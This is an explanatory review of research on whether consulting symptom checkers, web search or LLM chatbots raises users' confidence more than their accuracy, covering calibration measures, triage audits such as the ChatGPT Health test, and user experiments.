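# Does consulting an AI inflate user confidence beyond its accuracy?

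## What does it mean for confidence to outrun accuracy?

People take many everyday questions to search engines, symptom checkers (websites or apps that take symptoms and return possible diagnoses, advice on urgency, or both) or chatbots. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that produce text. Consulting any of these can change both how often people are right and how sure they feel. Psychologists, medical researchers and computer scientists have measured both and found that they do not always rise or fall together.

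Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical cases to resolve. Two participants whose case was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, sent very similar messages to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly. That user was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's conversation, and a single reply doesn't show how easily a slightly different message might have produced the opposite advice. If a real patient got the second reply and went to bed certain that he had a migraine, his confidence would have outrun the accuracy of the advice.

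We can only tell whether the student's confidence has outrun his accuracy by looking at his answers to many questions. He is either right or wrong about one headache, and a single wrong answer wouldn't show that he was overconfident, because someone who is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose a person answers a set of questions and attaches to each answer a confidence, meaning the chance, from 0 to 100, that the answer is correct. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that are correct. Then, in percentage points:

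Overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

A negative result means underconfidence. To find out what a consultation did, one compares changes:

Confidence inflation = rise in confidence caused by the consultation − rise in accuracy caused by it

Suppose a woman working alone answers 100 questions, gets 50 right, and has a mean confidence of 60%. With a chatbot, she gets 60 right and her mean confidence is 85%. Her accuracy has improved, but her overconfidence has grown from 10 points to 25. If the chatbot caused both rises, it inflated her confidence by 15 points, which is the 25-point rise in confidence minus the 10-point rise in accuracy. Had her confidence risen only to 70%, she would still be 10 points overconfident, but there would be no inflation because she was equally overconfident without the chatbot. Some rise in confidence is reasonable, since good advice is evidence that an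 answer is right.

Overconfidence can also grow when confidence stays the same. If bad advice cut her accuracy from 50% to 35% and left her confidence at 60%, she would again end up 25 points overconfident. Calling that inflation would be misleading because her confidence didn't rise. If a study reports only the final gap, readers can't tell the two cases apart.

Averages hide a good deal too. Someone who gives half her answers a confidence of 90 and the other half 50, and gets 70% right in each half, has zero overconfidence on average. Yet neither number means what it should. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share correct: answers at 70% should be right 70% of the time. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure the mismatch by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence:

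Expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

For the person just described, the error is 20 points. The vertical bars remove the sign of each difference, so a large error can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture of the two.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The simplest measure, which *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) employs, is mean confidence on correct answers minus mean confidence on wrong ones. A more robust one is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a correct answer, picked at random, carries more confidence than a wrong answer picked at random:

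AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence) ÷ (correct answers × wrong answers)

A pair consists of one correct and one wrong answer, and a tie counts as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Suppose Anna and Ben both get the same results as the woman with the chatbot, with 60 answers right and a mean confidence of 85.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
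| Accuracy | 60 | 60 |
| Mean confidence | 85 | 85 |
| Overconfidence | 25 | 25 |
| Confidence when right | 95 | 85 |
| Confidence when wrong | 70 | 85 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.5 |
| Expected calibration error | 31 | 25 |

Anna and Ben are equally overconfident on average, but Anna can use her confidence to find her mistakes. If she checks every answer she rated below 80 with a doctor or a second source, she catches all 40 mistakes in 40 checks. Ben has no such threshold, and if he checks 40 answers at random, he will catch about 16 mistakes.

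The bottom row may come as a surprise, because Anna's calibration is worse than Ben's: her answers at 70 are never right. Ben could reach perfect calibration by writing 60 next to everything, and he would still have no idea which answers to check. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a similar case, of someone who rates her correct answers at 90% and her errors at 80% while getting 60% right. She is badly calibrated and yet tells her good answers from her bad ones. The same split matters for machines. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has well-calibrated confidence with an AUC of 0.71. To bring the errors down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct ones. (Some scoring rules, chiefly for models, fold calibration and discrimination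 into one number.)

These measures require a confidence rating for every answer. Many studies instead ask for one estimate at the end, such as "how many did you get right?", to which Anna and Ben would both reply "about 85". One estimate is enough to compute overconfidence, but Fleming and Lau point out that it cannot distinguish a general habit of giving high ratings from an inability to recognize one's errors.

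### Confidence in what?

Anna's 85 measures her confidence in her answers. A researcher might instead have asked how much she knows about the subject, or how far she trusts the chatbot, and each kind of confidence has to be checked against something different. Confidence in an answer should match whether the answer is right. People's confidence in their own knowledge or skill should match how well they would do without the chatbot, and measuring that requires testing them later without it. Trust in the chatbot should match how often it is right. A person can, without contradiction, be 90% sure of an answer, think the chatbot is excellent, and know that she could never have worked out the answer herself.

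In the conceptual review *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) explains why AI makes the difference harder to notice. When a novice writes an essay without tools, its quality gives them some evidence of their skill. With an LLM, the essay can look like an expert's even though part of the competence comes from the system. Koch argues that people then judge their ability by the output. This is a hypothesis about people's confidence in their own ability, and measuring how sure they are of their answers does not test it.

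Experiments ask about all of these, often calling each one "confidence". Bean and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their own decision on a medical case. Steyvers and colleagues use "human confidence" to mean a person's estimate of how likely the LLM's answer is to be correct. Their participants were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of about 0.6 when they saw the models' ordinary explanations, but this result doesn't show how well people judge themselves. Users also differ in how they interpret the confidence score a chatbot displays for its own answer. The people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they had many different ideas of what that meant.

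Confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI can also move separately. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a dinner party or a staff retreat. Before and after each plan, participants rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's information. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's advice. Those who declined it gained more confidence in themselves, and those who took it gained more confidence in the AI. The second study randomly assigned 300 people to see advice or not. This time self-confidence appeared to rise more among those who saw advice, but the evidence for that reversal is thin. The two groups did not differ in average self-confidence after the task (p = .999), and the result rests on a weaker link between ratings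 before and after the task among those who saw advice (p = .042). The gain in confidence in the AI was much clearer. Neither effect carried over to a later event that everyone planned without help.

Pooling such experiments into one average effect of AI on confidence would therefore be a mistake, because the average might combine well-earned trust in a good adviser with unearned belief in one's own skill. Also, a rating of 6 out of 7 for planning a dinner party is not a probability, so one cannot subtract accuracy from it.

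### What each kind of experiment can show

People are often overconfident without consulting anyone, so a gap between confidence and accuracy after consulting an AI proves little about the AI's effect. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, note that researchers have used the term for overestimating one's own score, ranking oneself too high relative to others, and being too precise, as when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true figure, but fewer than half do. Mean confidence minus accuracy measures overestimation, but when people rate their confidence in single answers, it also reflects excessive precision.

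People overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people have only a rough impression of how they did and blend it with what they expected beforehand. Someone who expects 5 out of 10 might guess 3 after scoring 2, or 8 after scoring 9. A good adviser makes a task easier, so on this account its help should reduce overestimation, unless people also expect more of themselves because they have the adviser. Either way, the comparison group has to answer the same questions, because overestimation depends heavily on difficulty.

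In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test with ChatGPT. They scored three points higher than a sample without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. That overestimate is overconfidence, but to tell how much of it came from using AI, we need to know how much people without AI overestimate their scores on the same problems. The first study's comparison sample came from an earlier experiment, while a second study, with 452 people, included its own group without AI.

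A comparison group can reverse the impression that AI users are poorly calibrated. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants with LLM access who declared themselves 100% confident were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident participants without access. The LLM users were therefore better calibrated at that confidence level. However, they were also more confident throughout, so this comparison does not establish that their average overconfidence was smaller.

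In a before-and-after design, each person answers, consults, and answers again, so differences in ability between people don't affect the comparison. But answering twice may itself change confidence. In *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* (2022), witnesses who recalled the same event again became 1.6 points more confident with no adviser involved. An effect of that size could not explain a jump of 25 points, but it could account for much of a small one. Colombatto and colleagues raise the same concern about their own ratings, since finishing a task may raise confidence with or without advice. Adding a group that answers twice with no consultation in between controls for this effect.

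In a **randomised access** design, chance decides who gets the tool. This matters because people who seek advice differ from those who do not. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, those who asked for advice were less confident in themselves to begin with. Random assignment captures the effect of the whole consultation, including badly worded questions and good advice that the user ignores, but it does not show which step caused the effect. The result also depends on what the control group used. Bean and colleagues assigned people either to one of three LLMs or to whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. The control group was about as confident as the users of GPT-4o and Llama 3, and more confident than the users of Command R+. Access to an LLM therefore made people no more confident than their usual sources did, but both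 might have inflated confidence, because no group worked without help.

Researchers can also control whether the advice is right. In an experiment from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), described by Wharton Executive Education (2026), some participants solved reasoning puzzles alone, and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. Among those who consulted it, accuracy rose 25 points above the baseline when the chatbot was right and fell 15 points below when it was wrong. The experiment shows that people follow bad advice, but it can't show whether a real chatbot helps on balance, because the researchers chose how often the chatbot was wrong. If the two effects simply averaged out, a chatbot that was wrong 10% of the time would raise accuracy by 21 points, and one that was wrong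 half the time would raise it by 5. Accuracy would fall below the baseline only if the chatbot were wrong more than 62.5% of the time.

Planted advice is most useful for finding out what confidence responds to. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness* (2025), mean confidence on hard items was 63.3 after correct advice and 63.4 after incorrect advice. Whether people agreed with the advice made far more difference. On hard items with correct advice, confidence averaged 70.0 for answers that matched the advice and 56.5 for answers that did not. If the adviser were nearly always right, answers that matched the advice would nearly always be right too, and an experimenter could not tell whether confidence was tracking agreement or accuracy.

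## How accurate are symptom checkers and health chatbots?

How much confidence a tool's advice deserves depends first on how often the advice is right. Researchers usually measure this with an audit that involves no patients. They collect vignettes, which are short written cases with an agreed correct answer, enter each one into the tool, and count how often its answer matches.

Suppose a vignette describes a patient with a fever, a headache, a stiff neck and confusion, and the correct diagnosis is meningitis, an infection around the brain. A symptom checker lists encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain itself, first and meningitis third, and advises the patient to go to an emergency department. The checker is wrong if auditors count only the first diagnosis, but right if they accept the correct one anywhere on the list. It is also right about triage, meaning how urgently the patient needs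 care. Ceney, Tolond and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, reported separate scores for first place, the top five and the whole list. A checker can raise its whole-list score by listing more diseases, but a user who sees twenty possibilities still has to guess which one she has.

Triage often matters more to the patient than the diagnosis. Ateev Mehrotra, a health policy researcher at Harvard, said of this same example in Medical Xpress' *How accurate are symptom checkers?* (2015) that getting the patient to an emergency department quickly matters much more than knowing which of the two diseases she has. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, which can delay treatment, while over-triage means advising more urgent care than necessary, which wastes the patient's time and fills waiting rooms.

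### Symptom checkers from 2015 to 2022

*Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) was the first large audit of general symptom checkers. The researchers tested 23 free checkers on 45 vignettes: 15 emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung, 15 cases that needed a doctor less urgently, such as an ear infection, and 15 that needed only self-care, such as a viral cold. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time, in the top three 51% of the time, and in the top 20 58% of the time. When the correct diagnosis was not in the top three, it was usually not in the top 20 either.

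Triage advice was right 57% of the time, but this varied greatly with urgency:

| Care the case needed | Correct triage advice |
|---|---|
| Emergency care | 80% |
| Non-emergency care | 55% |
| Self-care | 33% |

Much of this pattern comes from caution. One checker, iTriage, sent everyone to the emergency department, so it got every emergency right and everything else wrong. It scored 33% overall because a third of the vignettes were emergencies. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of cases. If one user in twenty had an emergency and half needed no doctor, checkers with the accuracies in the table would be right about 45% of the time.

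*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding et al., 2022) tested 22 checkers in 2020 on the same 45 vignettes. Median triage accuracy was 56%, compared with 59% in the 2015 data, but the errors had become more dangerous. Checkers that could recommend self-care advised emergency care in 57% of emergencies, down from 79%. Over-triage was almost three times as common as under-triage in 2015, but by 2020 the two were about equally common. The study also compared the checkers with laypeople who had answered the same vignettes. A few checkers were better than the laypeople at recognising either emergencies or cases where self-care was enough, but none was better at both.

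Reviews of this early work found that accuracy varied widely. In *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten studies. The first-listed diagnosis was correct between 19% and 38% of the time, and triage advice was correct between 49% and 90% of the time. Results for the same checker also varied between studies. WebMD's listed the correct diagnosis first for 3% of patients with hepatitis C in one study and for 53% of general vignettes in another.

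Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues (2023), in *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers*, reviewed 14 studies, some of which also tested doctors. On Semigran and colleagues' 45 vignettes, 234 physicians reached the correct diagnosis 72% of the time, more than twice as often as the checkers. The gap in triage can be much smaller: in a study by Gilbert and colleagues, eight checkers averaged 90% and general practitioners 97%. Some results with real patients were far worse. Dickson and colleagues found that one tool agreed with triage nurses on the urgency of only 31% of 25,333 cases in the UK. Even a checker that is much less accurate than a doctor can be more accurate than the patient using it. In a study of 581 patients in Canada, Chan and colleagues found that a checker chose the right level of care for 73%, while the patients themselves did so for 58%.

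All 14 studies left some doubt about bias, and in one of them four of the five authors worked for the company whose app was tested. Some individual tools may still be good despite the low averages. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) tested one checker on real cases that had originally been triaged incorrectly, and the checker triaged 91% of them correctly.

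### How far to trust a vignette

Part of the spread comes from the evaluation method. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, point out that many vignettes come from medical textbooks and describe tidier cases than the vague complaints people bring to a symptom checker. Clinicians usually write them after learning the diagnosis and test results. The mix of emergencies and minor complaints in the vignettes seldom matches the mix among real users.

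The person who types in the case also affects the result. The vignette may not contain the answer to a checker's question, such as whether the pain spreads to the arm. Clinicians tend to fill such gaps with their own judgment, while laypeople guess or skip the question. The "correct" answer used for scoring may also come from one physician, a panel, or the researchers. A score can be too high because the case was unrealistically clear, or too low because the vignette didn't include the answer to a sensible question.

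Kopka and Feufel recommend sampling from real patients' cases, having two panels of physicians agree on the answers, and having at least two people enter every case. They suggest a minimum of 45 vignettes, mainly because that number has proved practical. LLMs complicate testing further because they can give different advice in response to the same message.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the part of ChatGPT meant for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, began testing it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variants,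 which produced 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether a remark by friends or family played the symptoms down.

Every prompt required the chatbot to choose one letter:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

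The prompt also told it to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had set the correct answers using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). They accepted only one level for half the vignettes, and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

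ChatGPT Health gave the correct letter 66% of the time when only one was correct and an acceptable letter 96% of the time when two were acceptable, or 81% overall. It did worst at the two ends of the scale. It recommended a doctor in 65% of responses for patients who could safely have stayed at home, and C instead of D in 52% of responses for emergencies.

The 52% figure attracted most of the attention, but it is based on very few cases. It represents 33 of 64 responses, all to variants of four vignettes about two patients. The first patient is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 28 of 32 responses, often noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The second is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack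 of insulin. The chatbot recommended the emergency department for this patient in 27 of 32 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it didn't send such patients to hospital.

After a reviewer pointed out that the study included few emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. Including these responses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The share of real emergencies that the chatbot would miss depends on how many resemble the asthma case and how many resemble the stroke, so neither figure measures it. In the published peer review, the same reviewer also objected that the 960 responses did not amount to 960 separate tests, because the variants had little effect on the advice.

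Remarks by friends and family affected the advice only in borderline cases, where two neighbouring triage levels were both acceptable. In those cases, the recommendation differed from the one for the unaltered vignette in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. In the more urgent cases with a single correct answer, under-triage was no more common when someone had played the symptoms down (13.4%, against 17.9% without the remark). Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) described the chatbot as easily persuaded by friends and family, which goes further than these results. Even in the borderline cases, only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the evidence that reassurance changed the advice is stronger than the evidence that it made the advice less urgent. Race and gender had no statistically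 significant effect, although the data were too sparse to rule one out.

ChatGPT Health has a separate safeguard, a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line, but it worked inconsistently. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios in which patients described suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. It appeared more reliably for one patient who had no method in mind than for three patients who did.

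### Were its confidence scores any use?

The prompt also asked ChatGPT Health to rate its confidence from 0 to 100%. Such a score could help users if it were lower when the advice was wrong. In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that the score averaged 79.3% for correct triage advice and 76.1% for incorrect advice.

Even this small gap may only reflect the difficulty of the cases. A chatbot might give slightly higher confidence scores on easy vignettes, and also answer them correctly more often, even if its scores don't separate right from wrong answers to the same vignette. When Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for differences between vignettes, higher confidence no longer predicted a correct answer. The odds of a correct answer were 0.78 times as high for each additional 10 points of confidence, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.54, so the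 data fit a moderate relationship in either direction. They concluded that the scores carried no useful information about accuracy.

Average confidence was nevertheless close to actual accuracy. If the two averages cover all 960 responses, as the accompanying statistics imply, mean confidence was about 79% and accuracy was 81%, so ChatGPT Health was slightly underconfident overall. But its scores distinguished poorly between correct and incorrect responses, with an AUC of about 0.61 if the scores followed a bell curve. A patient who saw "76%" beside advice would have had almost no reason to check it more carefully than advice marked "79%".

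### Why the answer format changes the score

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of the result came from the exam-like prompt. They gave the unaltered variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six newer general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompts, the models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time. On the four vignettes behind the 52% figure, 8 of the 48 responses (17%) under-triaged the patient, all for the asthma patient without measurements.

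The under-triage rates of 52% and 17% are not directly comparable, because the 52% covers all 16 variants. On the unaltered variants alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of four vignettes (25%), and with so few cases, the difference between 25% and 17% means little. Its overall score on the 60 unaltered vignettes was 80.0%, almost the same as the newer models' score.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then had an LLM rewrite the vignettes as a patient might phrase them, keeping all the facts, and a physician checked the results. They also let the models answer in free text instead of choosing a letter. Two LLMs assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

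| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The overall score changed by less than six points, but under-triage on the four emergency vignettes ranged from 17% to 50%. The replies about diabetic ketoacidosis show why. When the vignette contained no measurements, the models typically wrote that the patient should check her blood sugar and ketones (the acids that build up in this condition) now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The four-letter scale has no level for "today", and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached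 to it, so they often scored this advice as C, which counts as under-triage. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D, the most urgent level, every time.

About 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. A single-letter answer can't do either, and a test that stops after one message can't show what the model would have recommended once the patient replied.

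Requiring a model to answer by choosing a letter can also make it look worse. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models their own asthma case 25 times in each format. In free text, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended it 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, while the two Claude models still recommended it every time. An earlier version of the paper argued from such results that natural conversation improves triage. The researchers withdrew that general claim when free text lowered the scores on the original vignettes.

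These experiments show that the format affects the score, but they can't fully explain why. The models produced a new answer in each format, so their advice may have changed, and similar advice may also have been scored differently. The difference in wording may well matter to patients, since someone who reads "be seen today" may act differently from someone who reads "go to the emergency department now". The case of the asthma patient without measurements remained a problem in every format.

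The answer to the asthma case may not have been wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three physicians classified the case as an emergency based on asthma guidelines, noting that the patient's test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. The physician who reviewed the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for someone who could still speak in full sentences. If C were acceptable for the asthma patient, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate would drop from 33 in 64 to 5 in 64, or 8%. One physician's opinion is not enough to overturn the three physicians' classification, but with only four vignettes, a dispute about two of them makes the under-triage rate unreliable.

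### OpenAI's objection and where accuracy stands

OpenAI objected to the test on similar grounds. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and misrepresented the tool's performance in real use. According to Digital Health Insights, the company also argued that people are meant to use ChatGPT Health over several messages, adding context as they answer its follow-up questions.

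Ramaswamy and colleagues had already argued in their paper that the chatbot was unlikely to do better with the incomplete descriptions patients provide, because the vignettes gave it complete and well-organised information. They defended the forced letter as a way to get reproducible scores without interpreting the answers afterwards, but acknowledged that it could suppress the hedged advice a chatbot would otherwise give.

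Their argument holds for a single message but may not hold for a conversation. If a patient leaves out an important symptom, as one of Bean and colleagues' participants did, a good follow-up question could bring it out. Neither audit measured whether chatbots ask such questions often enough or whether patients answer them usefully. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask questions before giving its final advice. They consider this the most important missing experiment in the field.

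On these 60 vignettes, the chatbots of early 2026 gave acceptable triage advice about four times in five. This result is not directly comparable with the 57% that symptom checkers scored in 2015, because the cases were different and half of the 60 allowed two answers. A model's instructions also affect its score. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a prompt telling the models to reason like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.3%, although each score came from a single run.

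These figures also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model, when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it in January. The newest models in the replication were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released more capable ones. The newer models may well score higher, but we can't tell from the older models' scores by how much, or whether they would still get some emergencies wrong.

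### From the tool's advice to the user's decision

Even a perfect audit would measure only what Kopka and Feufel call technical accuracy, meaning how good the advice is when someone enters the case properly. It wouldn't measure what users then do. None of the 14 studies that Riboli-Sasco and colleagues reviewed tested whether people followed the advice, though in one, 65% of users said they intended to. Intentions are a weak guide to behavior, and people don't always follow advice from human services either. Among people whom the British telephone line NHS 111 advised to look after themselves or see a family doctor, 11% went to an emergency department.

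An audit also has no users, so it can't measure their confidence. The 79% in the ChatGPT Health test was the chatbot's confidence in its own answer, and a patient reading that answer might have felt much more or much less certain. Suppose a man judges the urgency of symptoms correctly 60% of the time and consults a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. If he always follows its advice, his accuracy will rise to 80%. If he accepts the advice only when it matches his own judgment, he will still be right 60% of the time, but each match may make him more confident.

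## Do people judge symptoms better, or only more confidently, after consulting a tool?

In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) tested how searching the web affects people's judgment of symptoms. They gave each of 5,000 American adults one short case and asked them to imagine it happening to a close family member. Participants named up to three possible diagnoses, chose how urgently the person needed care, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. They then searched the web however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

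Before the search, 49.8% of participants had the correct diagnosis among their three, and afterwards 54.0% did. Triage didn't improve. Participants correctly judged whether the patient needed care within a day 74.5% of the time before the search and 74.1% after. Average confidence, rounded to one decimal place, was 3.8 out of 5 both times.

After searching, people in this large sample diagnosed slightly more accurately but felt no more confident on average, which counts against the claim that searching inflates confidence. However, they gave one confidence rating for both the diagnosis and the urgency, and the unchanged average could hide gains in some people's confidence and losses in others'.

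The study also had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from 12 more minutes of thinking rather than from the search. About 85% of people kept their first diagnosis, while 9.6% switched from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 5.4% from right to wrong, which accounts for the 4.2-point gain. Levine and Mehrotra suggest that people may search for information that justifies the answer they already have. If that were the main reason most kept their diagnosis, one would expect them to become more confident, but on average they didn't.

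### When confidence did rise

*Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* (Lau and Coiera, 2008) describes an Australian experiment in which university students answered factual health questions, such as whether people can get AIDS from a mosquito bite. The students answered before and after using a search engine that covered only three trusted medical sources. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.0%, and the share of answers that students felt confident or very confident about rose from 59% to 93%.

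The worrying part is what happened to the wrong answers. Students felt confident about 55.3% of their wrong answers before searching and 82.0% afterwards. But there were far fewer wrong answers by then, so the counts are less alarming than the percentages:

| | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 350 | 727 |
| Right and unsure | 208 | 34 |
| Wrong and confident | 199 | 137 |
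| Wrong and unsure | 154 | 30 |

(Students gave no rating for 17 answers before the search.)

The number of confident mistakes fell by almost a third. Students' confident answers were right 64% of the time before the search and 84% after it. If "confident" means about 80% likely to be right, students were overconfident before the search, and their confidence was about right after it.

The students doubted 43% of their wrong answers before the search but only 18% afterwards, so they had no warning about most of the mistakes that remained. Yet their confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right even before the search. With only two levels of confidence, the AUC was about 0.53 before the search and 0.57 after it, barely better than chance.

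The way Lau and Coiera handled "don't know" answers may have exaggerated both rises. They counted these answers as wrong before the search, but dropped any response that was still "don't know" afterwards.

Lau and Coiera asked a different kind of question from Levine and Mehrotra, which probably explains much of the difference between their results. Lau and Coiera had checked that their sources contained the evidence needed to answer each question. A student who finds a page stating that mosquitoes don't transmit HIV has good reason to be nearly certain, but someone who searches for "headache" finds a list of possible causes and still has to choose among them.

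Medical training may matter too. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, students at Chiba University in Japan diagnosed 63.6% of cases correctly without Google and 76.2% with it, and their confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Like Levine and Mehrotra's participants, they were looking for diagnoses, but they had medical knowledge that could help them sort the results.

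### How sure people are before they ask

Many people are already sure of their judgment before they consult anything. For *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, Schmieding and colleagues had 91 American laypeople judge the urgency of 45 cases without help and say how certain they were each time. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022), in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, analysed the resulting 4,095 judgments:

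| Certainty | Judgments | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 1,350 | 71.8% |
| Rather certain | 2,031 | 56.3% |
| Rather uncertain | 656 | 53.9% |
| Very uncertain | 58 | 41.4% |

Accuracy rises with certainty, but barely rises between "rather uncertain" and "rather certain", which together cover most of the judgments. Across all judgments, certainty separates correct from incorrect ones with an AUC of about 0.58. Participants were rather or very certain of 83% of their judgments, and these included 79% of their errors. If they had consulted a symptom checker only when they felt uncertain, they would have checked about one in five of their mistakes.

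The participants also felt certain in 82% of over-triage errors, where they overestimated the urgency, and in 75% of under-triage errors, where they underestimated it. People who wrongly plan to stay at home are therefore slightly more likely than those who overestimate the urgency to have doubts that might lead them to seek advice, but three-quarters of the time they feel certain.

### What gets lost between a chatbot and its user

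The experiment by Bean and colleagues shows that little of a chatbot's knowledge may reach the person using it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have. The 1,298 participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers accepted an answer if at least one condition was on the doctors' list.

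When the researchers gave the full scenarios to the three LLMs directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, who mostly searched the web, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time, compared with roughly 43% for every group of participants, including the control group.

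Some users didn't give the model all the information it needed. In conversations with people, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 66% of the time, Llama 3 67% and Command R+ 73%, compared with more than 90% for each model when it was given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that 16 opening messages gave only part of the necessary information. One user with the gallstones scenario didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16 conversations, the user added more symptoms later, either unprompted or in answer to a question from the model.

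More disappeared on the way from the model to the user's final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. The participants' final answers contained 1.3 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant. Someone who picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have scored about 34%, so the participants were barely better than chance at recognising the good ones. (The scoring exaggerates this second loss somewhat, because one match was enough and a longer list has more chances of containing one.)

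Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with an LLM playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed much of the problem.

Bean and colleagues measured participants' confidence in their judgments of urgency only after the consultation. Users of GPT-4o were neither more confident nor more accurate about urgency than the control group. Confidence was higher when the judgment was correct, so it was at least somewhat informative about accuracy.

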